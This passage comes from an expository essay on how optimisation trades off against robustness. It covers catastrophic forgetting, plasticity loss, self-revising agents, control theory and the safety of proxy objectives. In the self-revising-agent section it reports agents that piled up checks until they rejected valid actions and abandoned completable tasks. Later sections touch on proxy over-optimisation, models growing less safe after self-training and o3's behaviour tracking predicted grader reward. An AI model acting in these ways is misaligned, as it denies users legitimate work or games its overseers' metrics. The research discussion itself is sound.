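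Most of the measured conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't of this kind. More varied data made CLIP more robust without any new constraint, and larger networks with more training data improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a fixed model and dataset, however, an engineer still has to decide which constraints to keep. Removing adversarial training usually raises ordinary accuracy but leaves the classifier highly vulnerable to attack, as the third premise predicts. Loosening ordinary regularisation usually doesn't cause a similar loss of robustness under natural shifts. For those shifts, the classifier with the higher ordinary accuracy is normally the better choice, unless there is reason to think it relies on a shortcut that will fail.

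## Long-run effects in systems that keep learning

Fine-tuning usually adds one more round of training to a finished model. A system that keeps learning while in use may go through thousands of rounds as its tasks and surroundings change, so even a small loss in each round can add up.

A system that keeps learning has to change to store new knowledge, but it also has to stay the same to keep old knowledge. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma, where plasticity means the ability to learn. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin explain in *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (2013) that a network with too much plasticity constantly forgets, while one with too much stability struggles to store anything new. The brittleness hypothesis concerns too much plasticity, but a system that can't adapt also fails when conditions change.

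### Catastrophic forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the first danger in 1989 with simple arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. A small network was trained on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, such as 1 + 6 and 6 + 1, until it got them all right. It was then trained on the 17 sums that add 2. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and was 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15. People who learn new word pairs that conflict with old ones forget the old pairs much more gradually.

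The network forgot because both sets of sums used the same weights. Sharing weights also lets a network apply what it has learned to new examples, so engineers can't just give every fact its own weights. French adds that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can often relearn it very quickly, although some losses are more severe. Pretraining on random samples from a highly regular subject can even prevent forgetting in later learning. This protection has limits, since pretrained language models still forget during fine-tuning.

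Elastic weight consolidation, the penalty described earlier, is meant to protect only the weights that matter for old tasks. The penalty on each weight is proportional to the weight's squared distance from its old value, its importance to the old task (F_i), and an overall strength (λ). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

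The penalty comes from treating the old data as evidence that makes some values of each weight more probable than others. The method approximates these probabilities with a bell curve centred on the old value. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, which gives the penalty its form. F_i measures how narrow the curve is. Near the old solution, it also equals the curvature of the old task's loss, so when F_i is large, even a small change to the weight raises that loss noticeably. Engineers can calculate F_i from ordinary gradients.

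An example with two weights, both starting at zero, shows why importance matters. Suppose the old task depends heavily on the first weight (F = 100) and hardly at all on the second (F = 0.01), while the new task only needs the two weights to add up to 1. The new loss is half the squared error of their sum. Setting λ to 1, and comparing the result with an equally strong penalty on both weights, gives:

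| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old task's loss | Error left on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Equal, with strength 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The two penalties protect the old task to the same degree, but the equal penalty almost completely prevents new learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first arrangement, and an equal penalty left it too little freedom to learn the second. Elastic weight consolidation let it learn both.

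They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Without the penalty, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1, while agents trained with it learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

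Stability constraints can restrict new learning more as tasks accumulate, because each task adds its own penalty. Suppose the new task and every old task pull on a weight equally strongly, and all the old tasks pull it toward its current value. With one old task, the weight moves half as far as the new task requires, and with 50, it moves about 2% as far. A network that protects everything it has learned may eventually be unable to learn anything else.

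### Losing the ability to learn

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new tasks even when no penalty protects old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring them to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the average difficulty stayed the same. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. The tests covered only the current task, so they did not measure forgetting of earlier tasks.

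In a second experiment, a network learned to distinguish five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

A simulated walking robot showed a more severe decline. Dohare and colleagues trained it with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. It walked well until the first change, then did worse after each one. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode.

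The collapse with constant friction shows that an agent can lose plasticity even when the outside world does not change, because its own behaviour changes its training data. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge found in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) that plasticity loss can also occur when the data stay the same.

They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After every rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Training on other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn at first, especially for larger models, but further training eventually made it harder for every model. The three smallest models they tested on a constant mixture of all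 eight languages showed the same decline.

The decline began later in larger models, roughly according to

number of 5-billion-token tasks before decline = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These predictions fit the results of Springer and colleagues, who found that longer pretraining made a 1-billion-parameter model harder to fine-tune but saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model.

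Both predictions extend far beyond the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and the effect they measured was small enough that differences between languages often hid it. Their results support a gradual loss of learning speed in language models, but not a collapse like the robot's.

### Constraints that keep a network adaptable

Networks lose plasticity partly because some units stop contributing. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so that its input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't make it active again. Large weights can also slow learning in a network with normalisation layers, because each update is smaller relative to the weights.

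Neither inactive units nor average weight size fully explains the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter language model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a steady rise in inactive units. Average weight size did not consistently track the decline either.

Keeping weights small often helps a network keep learning. In the image tasks, a penalty on large weights let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty also reduced the walking robot's decline, but it made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking. The network that learned 100 classes still lost plasticity even though it already used weight decay, which also keeps weights small, so this constraint isn't always enough.

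Dohare and colleagues had more success with continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few of the least useful units. It estimates a unit's usefulness from a running average of

|unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit with an average output of 0.5 scores 0.01 if its outgoing weights total 0.02 in size, and 2 if they total 4. Replacing the low-scoring unit barely affects the network. The new unit receives random incoming weights, so it can learn something different, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the 100-class experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. When a slight penalty on large weights was added, the robot also kept improving under constant friction.

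Weight decay and elastic weight consolidation both add a squared penalty, but their effects are nearly opposite. Elastic weight consolidation pulls weights towards an old solution, while weight decay pulls them towards zero regardless of their earlier role. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that the current data don't use shrinks to 37% of its size in 10,000 steps. This keeps the network able to learn but gradually erases old knowledge. Replacing units adds change instead of limiting it, and does so where the change will do least harm.

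Freezing all the weights is the limiting case of elastic weight consolidation. It prevents forgetting completely, but a robot with frozen weights would keep its old way of walking on a floor where that no longer works. In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, some popular training techniques, including normalisation and dropout (which switches off random units during training), also reduced plasticity. A technique that improves one training run may therefore not help a system that has to keep learning.

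Weight decay also provides one of the clearest cases in which a looser constraint helps first and hurts later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained language models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. The table shows which of the values they tried worked best:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay for reasoning after fine-tuning |
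|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, choosing the setting with the best pretraining score would have produced a worse model after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that a short-term gain can lead to worse performance later. But the usual default of 0.1 was too low even for pretraining in all four of the shorter runs, so tightening the constraint from there would have improved both results. Han and colleagues also measured only one later round of training, and they found lower performance on new tasks, not a collapse.

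### Agents that revise themselves

AI agents with fixed weights can keep changing by rewriting their own instructions, notes and procedures. Each rewrite can improve the agent or delete something useful.

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a system that finds symptoms in doctors' notes and rewrites its own prompt. Pythia began with only the name of a symptom. In each of seven rounds, the language model Llama 3.1 70B classified 200 notes, explained its errors and used the explanations to revise the prompt. Cagan and colleagues then tested the prompts on another 200 notes.

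Brain fog, a symptom of long COVID, appeared in 3% of notes, or about six of the 200 test notes. Pythia's sensitivity for this symptom, meaning the share of real cases it found, swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In the third and sixth rounds it found none, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%, since a system that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time. When Pythia revised its prompt to reduce false alarms, it began to miss real cases, and revising the prompt to find those cases brought the false alarms back.

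A better measure for rare symptoms is F1, which ignores correct negative answers:

F1 = 2 × cases found / (2 × cases found + false alarms + cases missed)

The table gives F1 on the test notes. The guiding agent was a second program that told Pythia to try another direction whenever its results stopped improving, and the word lists came from experts:

| Symptom | Share of notes | First round | Seventh round | With guiding agent | Expert word list |
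|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With the guiding agent, F1 for brain fog reached 0.47 on the notes used for revision but fell to zero on the test notes. Cagan and colleagues suggest that the agent gave the system more freedom to fit the quirks of the few cases available to it. A simpler method worked better: after all seven rounds, a selector chose the prompt with the highest F1 on the notes used for revision. This prevented the collapse, but only by choosing the first-round prompt for all three symptoms and discarding every later revision. The selector also missed a better prompt for brain fog from the second round, which had an F1 of 0.44.

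Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the same research group, presents this instability as a general risk for systems that improve themselves. The study is too small to establish that, since it had only six cases of brain fog and each one changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Rarity also doesn't fully explain the decline in F1, which was larger for shortness of breath than for chest pain, the less common symptom.

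Larger experiments have since found similar losses. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve expert-written guides, called skills, thirty times in a row without testing the results. The same models then worked as agents using the guides. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, their average success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Every model did worse. On medical calculations, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models achieved with no guide.

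To find out what the rewriting removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten guides from a one-sentence description of the topic. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the original points that appeared in all ten of these guides survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The rewriting had removed much of what only the expert knew, while keeping most of what the models would have written anyway. Restoring the lost expert points recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost points, which is good evidence that losing them caused much of the decline.

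This decline doesn't fit the hypothesis, because performance fell from the first rewrite. Agents that learn from experience can improve before they decline. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each task. By step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 63.7% without notes. At the next step, the agent condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%. Zhang and colleagues prevent such collapses by adding and editing short, separate entries instead of rewriting everything.

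The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports a slower version of the same pattern, in which a memory that is continually condensed by a language model helps an agent at first but later makes it perform worse than it would with no memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested which part of the process causes the decline. After 400 steps on a series of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with a memory that it kept rewriting and 76.6% with the raw records of its earlier attempts. Preventing it from overwriting old entries raised the 43.2% to 50.0%. Hiding the old entries while it wrote new ones, in addition to preventing overwriting, raised the score to 70.0%, which suggests that earlier mistakes were influencing later entries.

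*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models also became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, and that the decline grew over successive rounds. Tests of task performance could miss this.

Forbidding all revision isn't a good answer, because instructions become outdated when tools or rules change. A constraint on what each revision may discard can work better. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, let agents revise their procedures for customer-service tasks, starting from a version built for simple requests and using failures on complex ones as feedback. Some agents could revise freely. Others had to preserve the goals, output rules and precautions that had worked before. With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, the results were:

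| Revision | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 41.8% | 23.9% |
| Constrained to preserve earlier behaviour | 52.8% | 33.4% |

The constraint improved performance on both old and new tasks, so removing it caused forgetting with no offsetting gain. Yu and colleagues found that the unconstrained agents kept adding checks to their procedure after failures. Each check made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together they made the agents so cautious that they rejected valid actions and abandoned tasks they could still have completed.

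## Whether the failures must be catastrophic

Agents that kept rewriting their own guides got worse over many rounds, while the simulated walking robot ended up failing in every episode. Losses in experiments have been both slow and sudden, so the experiments can't settle whether loosening a constraint has to end in disaster. The fourth premise, that the losses are abrupt and large, therefore depends heavily on theory. There are separate arguments from the physics of complex systems, control engineering and AI safety that optimisation itself makes severe failures likely.

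### Forests planned for the wrong sparks

In the late 1990s, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argued that a system optimised for high output under known hazards becomes fragile to unknown ones. Their example is a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on a cell, with a known probability for each cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads between neighbouring trees until it has burnt the whole connected cluster. The forester wants a high yield:

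yield = share of cells planted − average share of cells burnt

If the forester plants at random, extra trees raise the yield only up to a density of about 59%. At that density, a cluster of trees begins to span the grid, and planting more mostly makes fires larger.

Planning where to put the trees gives a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid of 32 by 32 cells and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The yield rose above 0.9. The trees formed compact blocks separated by lines of empty cells, which acted as firebreaks. The firebreaks were closer together where sparks were more likely.

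A simpler forest shows why this is risky. Suppose the forest is a long strip, 99% of sparks land in the western half, and the forester can afford to divide the strip into 22 patches. With w equal patches in the west and e in the east, the average share burnt is

0.99 × 0.5/w + 0.01 × 0.5/e

The best division is 20 patches in the west and 2 in the east. The table compares it with two others:

| Patches, west and east | Average loss, expected sparks | Average loss, sparks spread evenly | Average loss, 99% of sparks in the east | Largest fire |
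|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 2 | 2.7% | 13.8% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 17 and 5 | 3.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 11 and 11 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The optimised forest loses the least when sparks fall where expected, but when they fall evenly it loses three times as much as the evenly divided forest. Carlson and Doyle found a similar reversal on their grid. When sparks fall evenly on a forest planned for sparks that follow a bell curve, large fires become more common than small ones, because a large patch is a bigger target. The planned forest is also sensitive to mistakes, because a single tree in a firebreak lets fire through, while an extra tree in a random forest hardly matters.

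In the middle row of the table, moving three patches to the east adds only 0.3 points to the usual loss but cuts the largest fire from 25% of the forest to 10%. Yield changes slowly near its maximum, so a small change from the best design lowers it only slightly. Carlson and Doyle themselves describe backing off from peak yield as a common engineering strategy.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, measured how cheap it can be. They replaced yield with a score that punishes large fires more than proportionally:

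score = (1 − share burnt)^α / α

With α at 1, this is the same as minimising the average loss. With α at −3, a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts as about 2,700 times as bad as one that burns 10%, instead of nine times. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 with α at 1, 0.900 at −3 and 0.888 at −5. The risk-averse designs therefore gave up less than two percentage points of yield, and they eliminated the possibility of losing the whole forest and made other large fires much rarer. Newman and colleagues conjecture that these designs also cope better with faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks, since their largest patches are smaller. They add that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

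They compare the plain yield-maximiser to a gambler who maximises expected winnings. Suppose the gambler bets at even money on a coin and wins 60% of tosses. Betting everything on each of ten tosses multiplies expected wealth by 6.2, but leaves the gambler with nothing 99.4% of the time. Betting a fifth of the money each time multiplies expected wealth by only 1.5, but can't lead to ruin. Maximising expected winnings is disastrous here, even though the odds are known and never change, because the score ignores risk. A score that accounts for risk fixes the problem.

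How common the largest fires are depends on further assumptions. Newman and colleagues calculate that in a two-dimensional forest, fires 100 times as large should be about 1,000 times as rare, but data on real wildfires suggest they are only about 10 times as rare. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle get the factor of 10 from a version of the model in which firebreaks are scarce. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a generalised version of the model produces its pattern of fire sizes only because Carlson and Doyle assumed three similar patterns at the start.

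The model supports "large" better than "abrupt". For the strip with 20 and 2 patches,

average loss = 2.5% + 22.5% × share of sparks in the east

so the average loss grows in proportion to the shift. The optimised forest still does better than the evenly divided one until about 9% of sparks land in the east, nine times the expected share. A forester who recorded where sparks fell could notice the change and move the firebreaks. A gap in a firebreak gives no such warning. If the two eastern patches merge, one spark can burn half the forest.

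Carlson and Doyle stress that the model isn't meant to be a realistic representation of any system, but it resembles training for average performance, which puts little effort into rare cases. One difference is that the forester has a fixed supply of firebreaks, while engineers can often add data or enlarge a network.

### The waterbed effect

A feedback controller measures how far a system is from where it should be and acts to reduce the error, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Its sensitivity at a given frequency, written |S|, is the error a disturbance causes with the controller divided by the error the same disturbance would cause without the controller. A value of 0.1 means feedback removes 90% of the error, and a value of 3 means feedback triples it.

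In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode showed that these improvements and deteriorations balance. If ω is the frequency in radians per second,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 to infinity

The law applies to linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time and that are stable both with and without the controller. The loop must also have at least two more poles than zeros, so that its response fades fast enough at high frequencies. Engineers call the result the waterbed effect, because lowering sensitivity at some frequencies raises it at others.

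Suppose a controller cuts sensitivity tenfold over a band 1 rad/s wide, which contributes −ln 10, or about −2.3, to the integral. If only 2 rad/s are available to offset this, ln|S| must average 1.15 there, so sensitivity rises to about 3.2. It would rise to only 1.26 if 10 rad/s were available, but to 100 if only 0.5 rad/s were.

If the system is unstable without its controller, the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions. With one unstable motion growing at a rate of 1 per second, the same tenfold cut in sensitivity raises sensitivity to about 15 across the remaining 2 rad/s of bandwidth.

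High sensitivity can lead to sudden failure. If sensitivity peaks at M, engineers can guarantee stability only while the controller's effect is less than M / (M − 1) times as strong as they assumed. With a peak of 3.2, the effect can be about 45% stronger than assumed before the guarantee ends, compared with only 1% for a peak of 100. Beyond the true limit, which may be higher, errors grow instead of dying away.

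Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, explains that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth, so the whole trade has to take place below it. In practice, a designer therefore can't spread the rise so thinly over high frequencies that it hardly matters, though this is possible in principle. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it.

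Stein applied the law to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable to fly without computer control. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, derives the peak from Stein's simplified curve:

peak sensitivity = exp[(π × growth rate + performance bandwidth) / available bandwidth]

For the X-29, with a growth rate of 6 per second, good performance up to 3 rad/s and an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, the peak is about 1.7. That is too high to guarantee the usual military safety margin. Engineers had to relax the requirement, but the two X-29s still made 374 test flights.

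When Grauer checked a detailed model of the aircraft, the integral matched Bode's law to every decimal place shown, but the simple formula was too imprecise for design work. Available bandwidth also depended partly on the controller. An added filter had raised it from about 25 to 40 rad/s, which in the formula lowers the peak from 2.4 to 1.7 because the same total is spread over a wider band.

Even the total can change when the conditions fail. In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) show that the integral is −π/2 for a loop with only one more pole than zeros, so the improvements outweigh the deteriorations. More generally, they show that if a system is stable without feedback, the integral depends on how much the feedback speeds up the system's natural motions.

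### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) bears more directly on optimisation. An LQG regulator estimates a system's state from noisy measurements, then chooses the actions that minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared control effort. It is the best possible controller for the system its designer assumed, but Doyle showed that such controllers have no guaranteed margin for error.

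The proof is a small example with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the controller's actions divided by the assumed strength. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1 / (d × f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the strength of the disturbances, and q is the weight on error relative to effort. With both at 1, the system tolerates actions at most 5.6% stronger than assumed. Raising q to 10,000 lowers this limit to 0.23%.

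The penalty on effort limits how strongly the controller acts, so raising q loosens a stability constraint. The controller then tracks its target more closely in the modelled system, but a smaller error in the model is enough to destabilise the real system. This example fits the third and fourth premises well.

Optimal control is not always fragile. A regulator that measures the whole state directly has a guaranteed margin, and can lose almost half its strength without becoming unstable. Doyle concluded that engineers must test the margin of each LQG design. He also suggested making the estimator slightly less than optimal, which gives up a little performance for more tolerance, as the risk-averse forester does.

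### Whether networks conserve anything

Bode's law is a theorem about linear feedback loops, and its proof doesn't cover the accuracy of a deep network. If a network steers a vehicle, the law can apply to small disturbances around a steady course, provided the other conditions hold. It doesn't apply to a classifier that labels one photograph after another, because there is no feedback loop.

On the shifts that researchers have tested, larger networks and more varied data have often raised ordinary and shifted accuracy together, so a gain in one does not require an equal loss in the other. Accuracy is conserved only when averaged over every possible way of labelling unseen inputs, where every two-class classifier is right half the time. Almost all of those labellings are random, and no real environment resembles them. The task with one strong feature and many weak ones does set a strict limit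 on accuracy under attack, but the limit comes from how that task is built.

Doyle's example is the closest parallel. Training a system to perform as well as possible under assumed conditions doesn't guarantee that it will work under slightly different ones, so engineers have to measure how much change it can tolerate.

### How much a safe objective must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent far more capable than today's systems. The designer gives the agent a fixed proxy reward that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

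Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from such an uninformed policy. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange everything in pursuit of a meaningless goal. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from maximising an uninformed objective, and they take it to be close to zero.

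Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these levels. The lowest permitted threshold is a base value, equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The definition therefore covers a range of severities. For example, if the contemporary value is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, an outcome of 0.49 is catastrophic even though it is only moderately worse than having no useful AI.

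Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ base value)

The KL term compares two coins whose probabilities of heads are the threshold and the base value. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome.

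With a threshold of 0.5 and a base value of 0.01, the KL term is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

If attainability is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

An example with a million groups of outcomes shows where the multiplication comes from. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to write the objective before learning which. In each group, 1% of outcomes are safe, and knowing that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others. For the outcome the agent ranks highest to be safe half the time, the objective must contain an average of at least 2.33 bits of information about each group.

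The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. People choosing between pairs of answers supply at most one bit per choice, so they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, which is expensive but possible. The requirement becomes prohibitive only when attainability is far lower. If attainability is one in a trillion, the requirement is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect very low attainability for a coding agent, because an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and any particular record is extremely unlikely to be attainable.

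### Independent rewards and perfect maximisation

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one outcome's reward doesn't help predict another's. Human preferences aren't independent in this way. Someone who dislikes a power cut on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday, and a short rule can cover an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues address this by sorting outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, and different cells are still independent. The same bound then applies, using the attainability of a whole cell instead of a single outcome. They argue that this changes little, since similar outcomes should be attainable or unattainable together.

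The argument depends heavily on that last step. Suppose a cell contains a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable or unattainable together, the cell has the same one-in-a-million chance, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, at least one is almost certainly attainable, and the bound falls to 2.3 bits. Many useful goals may be closer to the second case, since an agent can achieve a goal like "the lights stay on" in many different ways.

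The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable, and that the proxy stays fixed once the agent starts learning. If the designer could wait to see which of the million groups was attainable, the objective would need to cover only that one. Partly for this reason, Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it acts.

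Perfect maximisation is an equally strong assumption. The agent in the theorem knows the true environment and finds exactly the best policy for the proxy, however strange. Critics of such models object that intuitions from classical optimisation are a poor guide to trained networks. In a textbook problem, any variable missing from the objective may go to an extreme, but the weights of a network mostly don't. In the limit of very wide networks, the average weight hardly moves during training.

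Training a network to get a high score also doesn't mean that the network will pursue that score. GPT-3 was trained extensively to predict text, but if asked to choose its own training data, it wouldn't pick the most predictable text. Similarly, the brain learns partly by reducing prediction errors, but people don't stay in dark rooms, where their experience would be very easy to predict.

This is a good objection to treating every trained model as a perfect maximiser. It is weaker for systems that explicitly search for the highest-scoring output, as best-of-n sampling does. Long reinforcement learning may also bring trained models closer to perfect maximisers, since the behaviour of later versions of o3 depended more on their predictions of what their grader would reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained model with frozen weights will act as if it is maximising an objective.

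*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the paper behind the forum post on unlimited optimisation, has a similar limitation. It shows that an agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still lead to disaster, because the agent may give its highest score to a tiny region that people consider the worst. The paper proves that such values exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

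### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximises expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. Some combination of proxy and penalty weight produces a higher true value than no optimisation, however few bits the designer can supply. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

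An invented example shows how a moderate penalty can do better than either extreme. Suppose the starting policy takes an ordinary action 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a disastrous one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The proxy is right about the first two but gives the disastrous action a score of 1. The best policy at each beta is then:

| Beta | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
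|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.033 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

At first the good action gains the most probability, because it starts out 99 times as common as the disastrous one. As the penalty weakens further, the disastrous action's higher score outweighs its rarity. A team that saw only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. The true reward changes smoothly, but reducing beta from 0.1 to a third of that removes three-quarters of it.

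The measured over-optimisation curves show the same rise and fall. But the law guarantees only that a good setting exists for some proxy. It doesn't show how to find that setting or how close it is to the steep part of the decline. It also starts from an uninformed policy, whereas engineers usually start from a pretrained model that already contains a great deal of information about the world and what people want.

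### Choosing at random from the best actions

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a way to limit optimisation without needing a safe objective. Taylor gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what people have done. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the trusted source would produce each.

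No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, which gives

risk of harm ≤ original risk / q

If the original risk is one in a million and q is 1%, the new risk is at most one in 10,000, however inaccurately the objective scores the harmful actions. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a small divergence can make a rare event millions of times as common, as the heavy-tailed example showed.

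The guarantee applies to each choice, so risk can still accumulate. Over 10,000 independent choices, a risk of one in 10,000 per choice gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful action. The limit also restricts what the system can achieve. If a plan is so good that the trusted source would produce it only once in a billion tries, the system can reliably find it only when q is about one in a billion. The bound on risk is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

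*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. Adjusting that level seems to improve performance while risk builds up, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to keep this limit on risk when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

If the trusted source is a learned model, the original risk may be higher than it appears. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that a model that imitates people can't be certain they would never take some strange action, so it gives that action a small probability, which an optimiser can exploit. For example, if people never take a harmful action but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with q at 1% could take it up to 10% of the time. The paper proposes an imitator that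 rules out actions it isn't confident people would take, and an optimiser that may ask for help instead of acting. This remedy is theoretical, because computing such an imitator exactly is intractable.

### When success makes exploration look wasteful

A less formal argument is that successful systems become brittle because they stop looking for alternatives. James March made a version of this argument about organisations in 1991. He argued that organisations quickly see the benefits of refining a proven method, but see the benefits of experimenting only slowly, if at all.

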